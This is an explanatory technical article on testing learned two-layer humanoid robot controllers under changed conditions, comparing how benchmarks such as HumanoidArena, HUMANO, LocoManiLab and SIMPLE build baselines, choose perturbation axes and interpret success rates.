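# Testing learned humanoid control policies under changed conditions

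## Two-layer humanoid controllers and what a success rate measures

A humanoid robot has two legs, a torso and two arms, and is intended for places laid out for people, such as kitchens, offices and warehouses. The software that moves it is its controller. In *HumanoidBench*, Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024) still described humanoid controllers as wholly or partly hand-designed for particular tasks, with much new engineering for each new task and environment. Many research groups now instead train a neural network to turn camera images and joint readings into movement, using recorded examples or trial and error.

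A trained controller that does well in its training conditions can fail when a lamp has moved, the table is further away or the floor is slippery. To measure the effect of such a change, researchers run the same task many times, change only one condition, and compare success rates. On a humanoid, this comparison needs careful interpretation because most current systems have two learned layers, and either can cause a failure.

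### One kick through both layers

In *HumanoidArena* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 powered joints must kick a ball into a net three metres away. The ball starts somewhere in a square 2.4 metres across, and the robot has 1,300 control steps (about 26 seconds) to score. An episode is one attempt, from reset to success, failure or timeout.

The upper layer of the controller is the policy. It receives the instruction, an image from a forward-facing camera on the robot, the orientation of the trunk, and the angle and speed of every joint. From these it computes an intermediate action, 40 numbers that describe the motion the body should make next. They specify how far the trunk should shift and turn, its height, the angle of each joint, and whether the hands open or close. For the kick, a sequence of these actions describes steps toward the ball, a stance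 with the weight over one foot, and a swing of the other leg. The actions do not guarantee that the robot will stay upright during these motions.

The lower layer, called the tracker, general motion tracker (GMT) or whole-body controller, is responsible for keeping the robot upright. A small adapter converts the intermediate action into the format the tracker expects. The tracker then computes joint targets, the angles the joints should move to at that moment, without using a camera. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracker that several of the 2026 benchmarks use. It takes in the requested motion and the last 0.2 seconds of body readings, and outputs 29 target angles 50 times a second. At each joint, a simple feedback rule called a proportional-derivative controller turns the gap between the actual and target angles into motor effort.

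After the robot moves, the policy computes new actions using the changed camera view. HumanoidArena's policies produce 20 actions at a time, so at 50 actions a second they take in a new image roughly every 0.4 seconds, and the tracker handles whatever happens in between. In one episode that Wang, Xie and colleagues trace stage by stage, the first kick was too weak and the ball stopped short of the net. The robot walked to the ball, lined up its feet again and scored with a second kick. That episode counts as a success, the same as one in which the first kick scores.

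### Why there are two layers, and how each one learns

*Toward Robust, Contact-Aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (Gu, 2026), a doctoral dissertation on robots that walk and handle objects, gives the usual reason for using two layers: planning a task means reasoning over seconds, while balance needs far more frequent corrections. In Gu's system, the upper layer runs 10 times a second and the lower one 50 times. Gu adds that an engineer can record the command passed between the layers and check whether it was sensible, which makes it easier to tell a planning error from a tracking error. Gu also calls the hierarchy a design choice. A single network could map images straight to joint angles, and *HUMANO* (Symbiosis Robotics Team, 2026) describes one recent system, DPC, that has no separate learned whole-body controller.

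Policies learn by imitation. A human operator wears a virtual-reality headset, watches the robot's camera feed and steers the robot through the task, while the system records the images, body readings and intermediate actions as a demonstration. Training adjusts the network until its output for a recorded image and body state is close to the recorded action, so nobody has to define a good kick in advance. The weakness is that the policy has examples only of situations that operators got into. Gu found that small errors in execution accumulate over a long task and sometimes end it, because a planner trained only on demonstrations does not explicitly account for them. Some recent policies, called vision-language-action (VLA) models, start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, and are trained further on demonstrations until they output robot actions. Luo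 and colleagues ran one on top of SONIC and reported 75% average success over five tasks on a physical G1.

Trackers learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that brought higher rewards. In SONIC, the reward rises as the robot's body matches a reference motion from human motion capture, and falls with jerky commands, joints pushed past their limits and unwanted contacts. Training used 611 hours of motion and ran in simulation for seven days on 128 graphics processors. Simulation suits this kind of learning because it can score every instant of a motion and a fall damages nothing. A simulator can also vary its settings at random, a technique called domain randomisation. Luo and colleagues varied the static friction coefficient between 0.3 and 1.6, gave the robot random shoves, and added noise to the motions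 it had to follow.

The two layers are therefore trained on very different conditions. SONIC's training included millions of slippery floors and shoves but no images. A change in lighting can affect SONIC only by making the policy's intermediate actions worse. A slippery floor affects SONIC directly and the policy a moment later, when the camera view sways and the body readings become unfamiliar.

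A score therefore measures the two layers together. In HumanoidArena, a flow-matching policy, which learns to turn random noise into a sequence of actions, scored in 53.3% of football episodes with the tracker TWIST2 and in 13.3% with SONIC, although in each case its demonstrations came from the tracker it ran on. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *LocoManiLab* that the measured result depends on the pairing, the form of the command between the layers, and the training data. Some policies send only a walking velocity and arm targets and leave the gait to the tracker, while others send a full-body pose or a compressed code for one.

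### Success as an average over conditions

Let $c = (v, x, d, \ell)$ be all the conditions fixed when an episode begins: how the scene looks ($v$), where the objects and the robot are ($x$), the physics, such as friction and mass ($d$), and the task ($\ell$). The training distribution $P$ is the distribution of these conditions in the demonstrations. A test draws its conditions from a distribution $Q$, and a distribution shift is a difference between $Q$ and $P$.

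Write $\pi$ for the policy, $g$ for the tracker, and $S$ for the outcome of an episode, 1 for success and 0 for anything else. The success rate that a test tries to measure is

$$J(\pi, g; Q) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim Q}\,[\,S(\pi, g, c)\,],$$

the average outcome over conditions drawn from $Q$. In practice one runs a number of episodes and takes the share that succeed. A Diffusion Policy (another type that generates actions from noise) scored in 45% of its football episodes on SONIC, which is 27 goals in 60 attempts.

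That figure comes from a baseline test, one whose conditions fall in the same range as the training data, so that $Q = P$. To see how little it pins down, sort the conditions into groups $k$, where $P(k)$ is the share of baseline episodes in group $k$ and $p_k$ the success rate within it:

$$J(\pi, g; P) = \sum_k P(k)\, p_k.$$

A result of 45% could mean that the robot scores 45% of the time wherever the ball lies, or that it scores almost every time from one side of the square and almost never from the other. A group that never occurs in the baseline has $P(k) = 0$, so its success rate does not affect the sum. For example, HumanoidArena's baseline scenes have even light from all directions, so the baseline figure would be the same whether the robot scored every time or never under a single strong lamp.

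Before further training, Gu's planners completed their tasks in roughly 50 to 70% of simulated attempts. Gu then widened the range of starting positions for an object-carrying task, to 320% of the training range for distance from the object and 600% for the robot's heading. At the widest setting, the same kind of planner succeeded in 0% of attempts. Reinforcement learning on the wider range raised success above 80%, so the task was feasible from those positions, but the original demonstrations had not prepared the planner for them.

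### Four places where a shift can enter

A shift in appearance ($v$) changes the camera image and leaves everything else the same, for example through new lighting, a different wall texture, image blur or a slightly turned camera. The correct motion doesn't change, so a policy that fails was relying on a visual detail unrelated to the task.

A shift in position ($x$) is harder in one respect, because the correct motion changes too. If the ball lies outside the square that the demonstrations covered, the robot needs a different approach path and different footholds, and it will miss the ball if it replays a familiar motion.

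A shift in physics ($d$), such as a slicker floor or a heavier box, makes the same joint targets produce a different movement, even though the scene may look the same and call for the same plan. Such shifts are common when training trackers but rare in tests of policies. None of the seven shifts in *HUMANO* changes friction or mass, and the perturbed football tests in HumanoidArena don't change the physics either.

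Under a shift in the task ($\ell$), the robot must do something the demonstrations did not contain, such as reach a new goal or carry out a new sequence of steps. Rewording an instruction is a milder change because the goal stays the same.

A real change can fall into more than one of these four categories. Extra objects on a table, for example, clutter the image and get in the way of the hand. A shift of one kind can also cause another during an episode. In bad light, the policy may get the ball's position wrong, so the robot plants its foot in the wrong place and kicks weakly from a posture that no demonstration covers. The four categories describe what the tester changed, and finding out what went wrong inside the robot takes further work.

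### Reporting each change separately

Perturbation-conditioned testing builds a separate test for each named change and reports a success rate for each. A lighting test, for example, draws $v$ from a new distribution and keeps $x$, $d$ and $\ell$ as they were in $P$, with the same policy and tracker. This is a perturbed test, and lighting is its perturbation axis. The baseline result is reported with it for comparison.

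The football pair from above, which had a baseline of 45%, went through three such tests. It scored in 30% of episodes under a directional lamp with a random angle, in 33% with a re-textured goal net, and in 45% with the ball placed across a wider area. The pair seems to have more trouble with how the scene looks than with where the ball is, a difference that a pooled score of 36% would hide. With only sixty episodes per test, a 15-point gap is suggestive at best, but it is worth following up.

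SIMPLE, a 2026 benchmark of 60 tasks, instead stacks the changes in three levels. *Predicting Body-Part Engagement for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026), which used the benchmark, reports that the lowest level varies the table's material and the distracting objects, the next adds new lighting, and the top level also moves the objects involved in the task. *Being-M0.7* (2026) notes that each level keeps the variations of the one below. This design is a reasonable measure of general robustness but is less useful for finding causes. A drop at the top level may come from the new positions alone or from their combination with the new lighting, and no level tests the new positions alone.

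HumanoidBench is an example of the earlier practice. Sferrazza and colleagues tested reinforcement-learning algorithms on 27 simulated tasks. They gave the algorithms exact object positions instead of images and scored the control stack as a whole. Most results fell below the success threshold, but a two-layer version did better where its basic walking or reaching skills were sound.

The 2026 benchmarks test policies that learn from demonstrations and work from camera images, and they vary factors that HumanoidBench left fixed. HumanoidArena runs four types of policy on two trackers. HUMANO applies its seven shifts one at a time across 100 tasks. It uses the same tracker for every policy, so differences between policies are less likely to come from the tracker. LocoManiLab compares twelve policies on one tracker and two policies on five trackers, and adds tasks and rooms absent from training.

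In LocoManiLab, Wang, Han and colleagues found that the ranking of policies on familiar tasks largely held on unseen tasks and in unseen rooms, although success rates fell sharply. Rankings could still change with the strength of a visual perturbation or the choice of tracker. A baseline test is therefore a reasonable first way to compare two policies that run on the same tracker, but it predicts poorly how often either will succeed in a room it was not trained in.

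## Building the baseline test

A perturbed result can be interpreted only by comparing it with a baseline. If the baseline leaves a choice unspecified, such as which tracker the demonstrations came from, the effect of that choice can be mistaken for an effect of the perturbation. A tester therefore begins by fixing the tasks, the demonstrations, the policy's inputs and outputs, the tracker, and the success criterion. HumanoidArena is a good worked example because it describes each of these choices.

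### Seven tasks that involve the legs

Wang, Xie and colleagues looked for tasks in which the lower body does part of the work. In many other robot tasks, the legs only carry the hands to a table, and wheels would work just as well. Three of their seven tasks involve moving an object, and four involve using or crossing a room.

| Task | What the legs contribute | Success condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
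| Football | Approaching the ball, balancing on one leg, swinging the other | The ball's centre crosses the goal plane and stays within the net | 1,300 steps (26 s) |
| DoubleDesk | Walking from one desk to another with a hammer in hand | The hammer's centre of mass lies inside the basket | 2,000 steps (40 s) |
| P&PBox | Carrying a box to a shelf and adjusting the stance to the shelf's height | The box rests on the shelf with its centre over the supporting surface | 2,000 steps (40 s) |
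| OpenDoor | Stepping forward while pushing, and keeping balance against the door | The trunk passes the plane of the door frame with the robot upright | 1,800 steps (36 s) |
| SitSofa | Steering around two cartons, lining up, lowering the body | The pelvis or hips are in stable contact with the seat | 1,050 steps (21 s) |
| Boxing | Crouching for low targets and stretching for high ones | A hand comes within a set distance of the target | 1,500 steps (30 s) |
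| VisNavi | Steering past six obstacles and placing both feet | Both feet are inside the marked zone with the robot upright | 1,800 steps (36 s) |

The case for legs is stronger for some of these tasks than for others. A wheeled base cannot sit down or stand on one foot to kick. The reasons given for using legs in DoubleDesk are the distance between the desks and a height change the robot must step across, but wheels could at least cover the distance.

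At each reset, the simulator draws new positions from a fixed range. The door can be anywhere in an area of about 1.3 by 0.9 metres, and the boxing target is within 15 centimetres of one of two points on the punching bag. The simulator computes each episode's random seed from the task name and episode number, so every policy gets the same 60 starting situations in a given task.

### Demonstrations recorded through a tracker

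The operator records a demonstration by moving as the robot should move. Software fits the operator's pose to the robot's proportions, a step called retargeting, and sends the result to one of two trackers, TWIST2 or SONIC, which carries out the motion in simulation. Wang, Xie and colleagues collected 100 successful demonstrations per task with each tracker, 1,400 in total.

Operators react to how the tracker carries out each request, so they used different corrections, footholds and contact timings with TWIST2 and SONIC to finish the same task. Because the two sets of demonstrations differ in these ways, even though they share a format, the baseline is a matched test in which each policy runs on the tracker used to collect its training demonstrations.

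The training set contains only successes and lacks some situations. For example, no demonstration shows the robot picking a hammer up from the floor, because the trackers could not perform that movement even with a human operator controlling the robot. Once the hammer falls in a DoubleDesk episode, the episode has failed, but the robot keeps running until the 40 seconds are up.

Wang, Han and colleagues report that HumanoidArena has about five hours of demonstrations, which averages roughly 13 seconds each. The time limits range from 21 to 40 seconds, so a robot often has time for a second try.

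### What goes into the policy and what comes out

The camera image reaches the policy shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and the body readings arrive as a body state of 64 numbers. The policy gets no earlier images, so once the ball leaves the camera's view, the input contains no record of where it was. The body state consists of:

- 6 numbers for the orientation of the trunk,
- 29 joint angles,
- 29 joint speeds.

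The six-number form of the orientation changes smoothly as the robot turns, which makes it easier for a network to learn from than three angles. Three angles would be enough to describe the orientation, but an angle jumps from 360 degrees back to zero when the robot completes a turn. The 64 numbers don't include the robot's position in the room, so the policy has to estimate the distance to the ball from the image.

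The 40 numbers of the intermediate action divide up as follows:

- 2 for the horizontal shift of the trunk,
- 1 for the height of the trunk,
- 6 for its target orientation,
- 29 for the target joint angles,
- 2 for the hands, each of which is either open or closed.

### Adapters for two trackers

Neither tracker accepts the 40 numbers as they stand. Write $u_t$ for the intermediate action at step $t$, $s_t$ for the tracker's body readings, $g$ for the tracker and $\psi_g$ for the adapter that belongs to it. The joint targets are then

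$$q_{t+1} = g\big(s_t,\ \psi_g(u_t)\big).$$

*TWIST2* (Ze, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines a command of 35 numbers: forward and sideways velocity, trunk height, two tilt angles, a turning rate, and 29 joint angles. The adapter can therefore pass on the height and joint angles almost unchanged, but it has to convert shifts into velocities and the six orientation numbers into tilts and a turning rate. At 50 steps a second, a shift of one centimetre per step becomes a velocity of half a metre per second. The command does not include hand commands, which must reach the hands separately.

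Like the TWIST2 command, HumanoidArena's action specifies horizontal movement in relative terms and includes every leg joint. Ze and colleagues use relative movement because a robot following absolute positions would need an accurate estimate of where it is in the room. They include the leg joints because a walking velocity alone cannot describe a kick. With the TWIST2 command, their policy on a physical G1 kicked a T-shaped box to its target in 6 of 7 trials.

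SONIC works differently inside. Luo and colleagues gave it three encoders, networks that compress a requested motion into a short code called a motion token. One encoder takes robot joint motion, another takes human body motion, and the third takes head and hand positions together with robot leg motion. A decoder then combines the token with recent body readings to compute joint targets. HumanoidArena uses the robot-motion encoder because differences in the operators' height could have introduced errors with the human-motion encoder. The policy outputs the same 40 numbers as for TWIST2 and never handles the token, which SONIC computes internally.

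Even with a common format, a policy can still depend on its tracker. Ze and colleagues gave their policy its past commands instead of measured joint angles, partly to separate the policy from the tracker. In HumanoidArena, 58 of the 64 body-state numbers are measured joint angles and speeds, which depend on how the tracker carried out the last command.

### When an episode counts as a success or a fall

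All seven tasks use the same fall rule. A fall is a torso tilt beyond 60 degrees that lasts for five consecutive steps (a tenth of a second), so a brief lurch does not count. A tilt beyond 75 degrees, or a contact force of 50 newtons on the body while it is tilted, ends the episode immediately.

Under a separate rule, a robot counts as standing if its trunk is at least 0.45 metres high and its torso's alignment with the vertical is at least 0.60. If that alignment is a cosine, 0.60 corresponds to a lean of about 53 degrees, so a robot bent over at 55 degrees would count as neither standing nor fallen.

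The success conditions are equally exact, but each leaves something out. Football success depends only on where the ball ends up, so a goal on the second kick counts as much as one on the first. In a perturbed test, a change could make many first kicks miss without lowering the success rate, as long as the robot has time to kick again. Boxing measures only distance, so a light touch counts as a punch. In DoubleDesk, a robot that drops the hammer just short of the basket scores zero, the same as one that never finds the desk.

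Logging the number of kicks and the times of the goal and any fall would recover much of this detail. Wang, Han and colleagues record falls, foot slip, power use and completion time for LocoManiLab's successful episodes. In one combination of policy, tracker and task type, the robot fell in nearly 23% of the episodes that counted as successes.

### Baseline results with matched trackers

Wang, Xie and colleagues compared four policies. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) outputs a block of future actions in one pass, whereas Diffusion Policy and Flow Matching start with random noise and refine it into actions. π0.5 is a vision-language-action (VLA) model whose training started from an existing general-purpose robot model. The team trained a separate model for each policy and task, using the same demonstrations and 100,000 training steps for all four policies.

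The table gives success rates in per cent, from 60 episodes per task. The last two columns give the average success rate and the fall rate over all 420 episodes.

| Tracker and policy | Football | DoubleDesk | P&PBox | OpenDoor | SitSofa | Boxing | VisNavi | Average | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST2, ACT | 26.7 | 15.0 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 58.3 | 13.3 | 39.0 | 6.4 |
| TWIST2, Diffusion Policy | 46.7 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 68.3 | 73.3 | 51.7 | 30.0 | 47.1 | 10.5 |
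| TWIST2, Flow Matching | 53.3 | 16.7 | 38.3 | 76.7 | 68.3 | 63.3 | 26.7 | 49.0 | 7.4 |
| TWIST2, π0.5 | 26.7 | 1.7 | 46.7 | 28.3 | 60.0 | 51.7 | 13.3 | 32.6 | 3.3 |
| SONIC, ACT | 16.7 | 18.3 | 56.7 | 78.3 | 73.3 | 56.7 | 33.3 | 47.6 | 8.6 |
| SONIC, Diffusion Policy | 45.0 | 36.7 | 75.0 | 85.0 | 78.3 | 76.7 | 23.3 | 60.0 | 8.3 |
| SONIC, Flow Matching | 13.3 | 38.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 15.0 | 70.0 | 38.3 | 45.5 | 5.7 |
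| SONIC, π0.5 | 10.0 | 43.3 | 71.7 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 23.3 | 51.2 | 5.2 |

The best policy depends on the tracker. Flow Matching leads with TWIST2 but comes last with SONIC, where Diffusion Policy leads. Flow Matching's lead is less convincing, with successes in 206 of 420 episodes against 198 for Diffusion Policy. With SONIC, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 252 episodes, well ahead of π0.5 with 215. Diffusion Policy is the best choice if the same policy must be used with both trackers.

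Flow Matching ranks last with SONIC because of two tasks, football and SitSofa. On SitSofa it succeeded in 15% of episodes, compared with 73 to 78% for the other three policies with the same tracker. On four of the remaining five tasks, it did better with SONIC than with TWIST2. The training settings list a single random seed, so the SitSofa result may reflect one bad training run. Retraining the model with other seeds would show whether it does.

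π0.5 fell least with both trackers. The difference is clear with TWIST2 (14 falls, against 27 for ACT, the next lowest) and tiny with SONIC (22, against 24 for Flow Matching). Wang, Xie and colleagues call it the most stable of the four. But with TWIST2 it also had the lowest average success, and at least 269 of its 420 episodes ended in neither a success nor a fall. A robot that hesitates in front of a door until time runs out has a perfect fall rate. Low fall rates are therefore good news only when success rates hold up too.

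### Baselines too low to lose anything

With TWIST2, π0.5 completed DoubleDesk once in 60 attempts. A perturbation can lower that success rate by at most 1.7 percentage points, so a perturbed test would show almost no loss even if the policy failed every attempt. Someone comparing only the losses could mistake π0.5 with TWIST2 for the most robust policy in the table.

Low baseline success is widespread in *HUMANO*, whose 100 tasks are harder for current policies. Average baseline success ranges from 4.6% for Diffusion Policy to 28.5% for GR00T N1.7, a VLA model from NVIDIA. On a group of ten tasks that involve moving an object to a goal, Diffusion Policy scored 0.4%, equivalent to one success in 250 attempts. LocoManiLab's twelve policies averaged between 14.7% and 80.2% on the tasks they trained on, which leaves more room to measure a drop.

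A tester can raise a low baseline by changing the training. On HUMANO's ten basic tasks, GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 21.6% of attempts when one model learned all ten, and in 40.4% when each task had its own model. It succeeded in 54.4% when it was trained first on all eight groups of tasks and then briefly on the basic ones. An average can still hide tasks that always fail. With separate models, the robot never managed to kick the ball or press the button.

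The tester has to keep the chosen training recipe fixed, because its effects are large and hard to predict. In HumanoidArena, training one Diffusion Policy on all seven tasks raised its average on the four scene tasks with TWIST2 from 55.8% to 73.3%. With SONIC, the same change lowered the result on the box task from 75% to zero.

### One command format for all policies

Luo and colleagues directly tested how much the command format matters by training two versions of the same VLA model. One output SONIC's motion tokens, and the other output explicit human body poses for SONIC to encode. Over three tasks on a physical robot, the token version averaged 68% and the pose version 27%. On the longest task, which ends with the robot stepping on a pedal to open a bin and throwing a can inside, the scores were 60% and 0%. The exact figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 20 trials, but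 the gap is too large to ignore. If two research groups had tested different policies, each with a different format, the effect of the format would have looked like a difference between the policies.

All policies in a comparison therefore need the same format, and the 2026 benchmarks use two. HumanoidArena's format has 40 explicit numbers. *HUMANO* uses 78 numbers, made up of a 64-number SONIC motion token and seven commands for each hand. Wang, Han and colleagues also used SONIC tokens, and finger targets, for LocoManiLab's main comparison of twelve policies.

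The explicit format suits questions about trackers because an engineer can read a requested knee angle directly, and any tracker can run the policy once someone has written an adapter. However, the format can only command each hand to open or close. Tokens allow finer hand commands, and Luo and colleagues' results suggest they are easier to learn than explicit body poses, although nobody in these studies compared them with the 40-number action. But only SONIC's decoder can interpret the tokens. When Wang, Han and colleagues studied five trackers, they had to train each policy separately for each tracker's format, on demonstrations recorded with that tracker.

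Baselines from different benchmarks are not interchangeable, even with the same tracker and type of policy. Diffusion Policy on SONIC averages 60.0% in HumanoidArena, 14.7% on LocoManiLab's training tasks and 4.6% in HUMANO. The benchmarks use different tasks and command formats, and the number of tasks per model also varies: one in HumanoidArena, 10 or 20 in HUMANO and 50 in LocoManiLab. A drop of ten percentage points would be modest in HumanoidArena but impossible in HUMANO, where the average is already below 10%.

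## Choosing which conditions to change

After setting a baseline, the tester picks the perturbation axes. An axis is worth including if the robot is likely to meet the change in use and if a drop in performance along the axis points to a particular weakness. HumanoidArena has three axes and HUMANO has seven. Axes with similar names can involve very different changes, so it helps to check what the simulator does in each test.

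### Three axes in HumanoidArena

Wang, Xie and colleagues designed each axis to isolate one kind of failure. The visual axis should expose failures to perceive the scene. The semantic axis should expose failures to identify the object the instruction refers to, and the execution axis should expose failures to adapt the body's movement to a new layout.

HumanoidArena's visual test replaces the baseline's even dome light with a distant light, which shines from one direction like the sun. Before each episode, the simulator tilts this light by up to 20 degrees about each of two axes and gives it a new brightness and a slight tint. This changes the shadows, highlights and contrast but leaves every object in place. The test therefore changes the light's type, brightness and colour as well as its direction, although the main text describes it as a change in direction.

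The execution test samples object positions from a wider range than the original, without changing the physics or the control frequency. The wider range includes the original one, so some episodes still start from positions that the demonstrations covered.

The semantic test replaces one item in the scene with a variant. The replacements differ from task to task:

| Task | Item | Variant |
|---|---|---|
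| Football | Goal net | New texture |
| DoubleDesk | Room walls | New texture |
| P&PBox | Room | Extra objects on the desk |
| OpenDoor | Door | New texture |
| SitSofa | Room walls | New texture |
| Boxing | Target on the punching bag | Green cube instead of a green sphere |
| VisNavi | Wet-floor sign marking the goal | A "semantic variant", with no further description |

### Seven axes in HUMANO

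HUMANO-Plus, the perturbed part of *HUMANO*, divides its changed conditions into seven shifts. Each policy attempts each of the 100 tasks 25 times under each shift, for a total of 17,500 perturbed episodes per policy.

| Axis | What changes | What it should test |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor | Five objects unrelated to the task appear near the work area | Coping with visual and physical clutter |
| Lighting | The lights are coloured, fewer or dimmer | Coping with new illumination |
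| Background | The task moves to a room absent from training | Using cues from the task instead of a memorised room |
| Camera viewpoint | The head cameras turn 10 to 20 degrees sideways and 10 to 20 degrees up or down | Coping with a shifted view |
| Language | A reworded instruction with the same meaning | Understanding other phrasings |
| Sensor noise | Blur of 1 to 10 pixels (standard deviation) on the camera images | Coping with poor images |
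| Robot initial state | The robot starts 10 to 15 centimetres away or turned by about 10 to 15 degrees | Correcting for a different start |

For every axis except background, the tester takes a baseline episode, changes only that factor, and stores the result for use with every policy. Each perturbed episode therefore has a matching baseline episode with the same objects in the same places. If a policy succeeds in the baseline episode and fails in the perturbed one, the change probably caused the failure, although a policy that starts from random noise can also give different results on two identical attempts.

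Background is harder to isolate, because a new room changes the walls, furniture and free floor at once. HUMANO reserves 30 of its 90 rooms for this test. The software fits a task into a reserved room by shifting and turning the room around it, and hides furniture that would block the robot's path. The task's table and objects keep their arrangement, but the table gets a surface material that the training data never used. *HUMANO* calls this a compound shift and warns against attributing its effect to room layout or appearance alone.

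The two benchmarks also differ in the lighting used for training. HUMANO's baseline already varies the colour of six lights from a warm orange to a bluish white, so its policies train with some variety, while HumanoidArena's policies train under the dome light only. A larger drop in performance under changed lighting in HumanoidArena could therefore come from its narrower training data as easily as from a weaker policy.

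Some of HUMANO's changes could make a task impossible, so the software checks them in advance. It rejects distractors that would collide with something or lie outside the camera's view, and starting positions that would put the robot in contact with furniture or take its feet off the ground. The checks don't depend on whether a policy succeeds, which matters because discarding the episodes that policies fail would make every policy look robust.

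### Why a retextured door does not test understanding

HumanoidArena's main text describes the semantic test as adding distractors similar to the target, under the same instruction, to check whether the policy identifies the right object. The appendix instead defines "semantic" as replacing an item without changing the goal or what the robot can do with the item. In four of the seven tasks, the replacement is just a new texture. Only P&PBox adds distractors, and its description doesn't indicate that they resemble the box.

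Changing a door's texture does not test whether the robot knows which object the instruction refers to. The scene contains only one door, so a policy can pass by walking to it and ignoring the instruction. Even a policy that follows instructions perfectly can fail if its vision network does not recognise the new surface. With SONIC, π0.5 got through the original door in 66.7% of episodes and through the retextured one in 8.3%. This serious weakness concerns the door's appearance, so demonstrations with more varied doors would be a more promising remedy than better language training.

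HumanoidArena trains each model on a single task, which would weaken a test of understanding even if the distractors were similar. The model never has to use the instruction to decide what to do, so it can learn to open the door whenever it is switched on.

A proper test needs at least two objects that could be the target and an instruction that specifies which one is. HUMANO has ten such tasks, but they make up its Goal suite, a group of ordinary tasks, rather than one of its seven shifts. In one task, the scene contains a basket, a box and a tray, and the robot must put an apple in the basket, in the box or on the tray, depending on the instruction.

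Even then, the success rate mixes two abilities. Let $a$ be the probability that the robot goes for the right target and $m$ the probability that it completes the movement once it has done so. The success rate is

$$s = a\,m.$$

On the Goal suite, GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 19.2% of baseline attempts. On a task with three possible targets, that rate could come from a policy that always chooses the right target but completes only 19.2% of its movements ($a = 1$, $m = 0.192$), or from one that picks a target at random and completes 57.6% of them ($a = 1/3$, $m = 0.576$). A tester can tell these apart by starting the same scene once with each instruction and logging which target the robot approaches. A robot that heads for the basket all three times is ignoring the instruction, whether or not the apple ends up inside.

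HUMANO's distractor axis deliberately leaves out objects that are the same as, or closely related to, anything the task involves. For example, a robot told to pick up an apple will not find a second apple beside it. This keeps the instruction unambiguous, but it means the axis tests how the robot handles clutter. Neither benchmark therefore tests, under perturbed conditions, whether the robot can tell its target from a lookalike.

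### Other names that need care

HumanoidArena's execution axis changes only the positions of objects, so "object position" would be a more accurate name. The current name suggests a test of movement, and perhaps of the tracker, but the tracker receives no information about the objects. The policy has to judge the new distance from the camera image before it can plan any steps. If the robot stops short of a ball that is further away than usual, it may have misjudged the distance or failed to produce a suitable approach, and the success rate is the same in both cases.

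Such labels also cause confusion when other researchers compare benchmarks. A table in *HUMANO* lists HumanoidArena as testing visual, semantic and temporal generalisation but leaves the spatial column empty, although HumanoidArena's execution test changes only where objects are placed.

*HUMANO*'s labels are sometimes broader than its tests. The "sensor noise" axis adds blur, and *HUMANO* notes that the result does not extend to other sensor corruption. A grainy image in a dark room or a dropped frame could affect a policy differently. The "robot initial state" axis moves or turns the whole robot but keeps its joint angles, so it does not test whether the robot can start with a raised arm or bent knees.

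HUMANO's versions of ACT and Diffusion Policy do not receive an instruction, so the language axis, which rewords instructions, cannot affect them. ACT's success rate was 11.2% in the baseline and 11.3% with reworded instructions, and Diffusion Policy's was 4.6% and then 4.3%. These small differences give a rough idea of how much scores vary when a change has no effect. They also show that a policy can look robust on an axis because it never receives the input that the axis changes.

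Wang, Han and colleagues state that LocoManiLab's "unseen scene" tests have new tasks as well as new rooms, so they measure the combined effect. HUMANO's background axis puts a familiar task in an unfamiliar room, but no part of LocoManiLab does. GR00T N1.7 fell from 68.2% on LocoManiLab's familiar tasks to 6.4% on the unseen-scene tests, while in HUMANO it scored 28.5% in both familiar and reserved rooms. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the new tasks probably explain much of the difference. Success in LocoManiLab was already down to 11.5% on new tasks in familiar rooms. HUMANO's policies also train in a wider variety of rooms, which may make another new room affect them less.

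Before relying on an axis, a tester can ask whether a policy could pass without the ability it is meant to test, and whether a policy with that ability could fail for some other reason. For the retextured door, the answer to both questions is yes. HUMANO's camera axis is a better test because the scene, the robot's posture and the correct motion stay the same while the view shifts. A policy that reads positions straight from the image, without accounting for the camera's direction, will tend to reach for the wrong place.

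### One change at a time, or several together

SIMPLE's stacked levels and LocoManiLab's settings are presets, which switch on several changes together. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SIMPLE*, specify what each level contains:

- Level 0 adds distracting objects and varies the background.
- Level 1 also varies surface materials and lighting.
- Level 2 also varies the starting positions of the objects and the robot.

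Even Level 0 includes changes, so it is not an unchanged baseline for the other levels. The main text numbers the same levels from 1 to 3, so "Level 2" is ambiguous unless a paper specifies the numbering.

LocoManiLab's Low preset changes textures and lighting. Mid adds changes to the camera and how materials reflect light, and High adds distractors, lens distortion and a different robot colour. Wang, Han and colleagues caution that the presets combine changes and are not separate scales of severity. A policy that succeeds at Mid but fails at High may be sensitive to any one of the three additions, or to a combination.

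LocoManiLab starts each perturbed episode from the same layout as its unperturbed counterpart, using the same random seed and the same small random offsets to the robot and objects. Adding distractors could disturb this match, so the software first returns the robot and task objects to their standard places and then applies the offsets. The presets therefore combine many visual changes without changing the starting layout, whereas SIMPLE's Level 2 changes both.

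Presets are closer to deployment in that they change several conditions at once. A robot that moves from a laboratory to a kitchen meets new lighting, new surfaces and a new layout together, and a policy that copes with each separately may not cope with all of them. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of baseline episodes, 50% under new lighting and 50% with new object positions. If the two losses added up, it would succeed in 40% of episodes with both changes. It might instead succeed in only 20%, because shadows make it misjudge distances and unfamiliar positions leave it less room for error.

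The extra loss is called an interaction. Write $J_0$ for the baseline success rate, $J_A$ and $J_B$ for the rates under each change alone, and $J_{AB}$ for the rate under both. The interaction is

$$I = J_{AB} - J_A - J_B + J_0,$$

which in this example is $20 - 50 - 50 + 60 = -20$ percentage points. One-at-a-time testing supplies $J_0$, $J_A$ and $J_B$ but says nothing about the combination. A cumulative preset that adds lighting first supplies $J_0$, $J_A$ and $J_{AB}$, so the new positions appear to cost 30 points, when on their own they cost 10. Had the designers added positions first, lighting would have appeared to cost the 30 points. The blame depends on the order in which the levels stack up.

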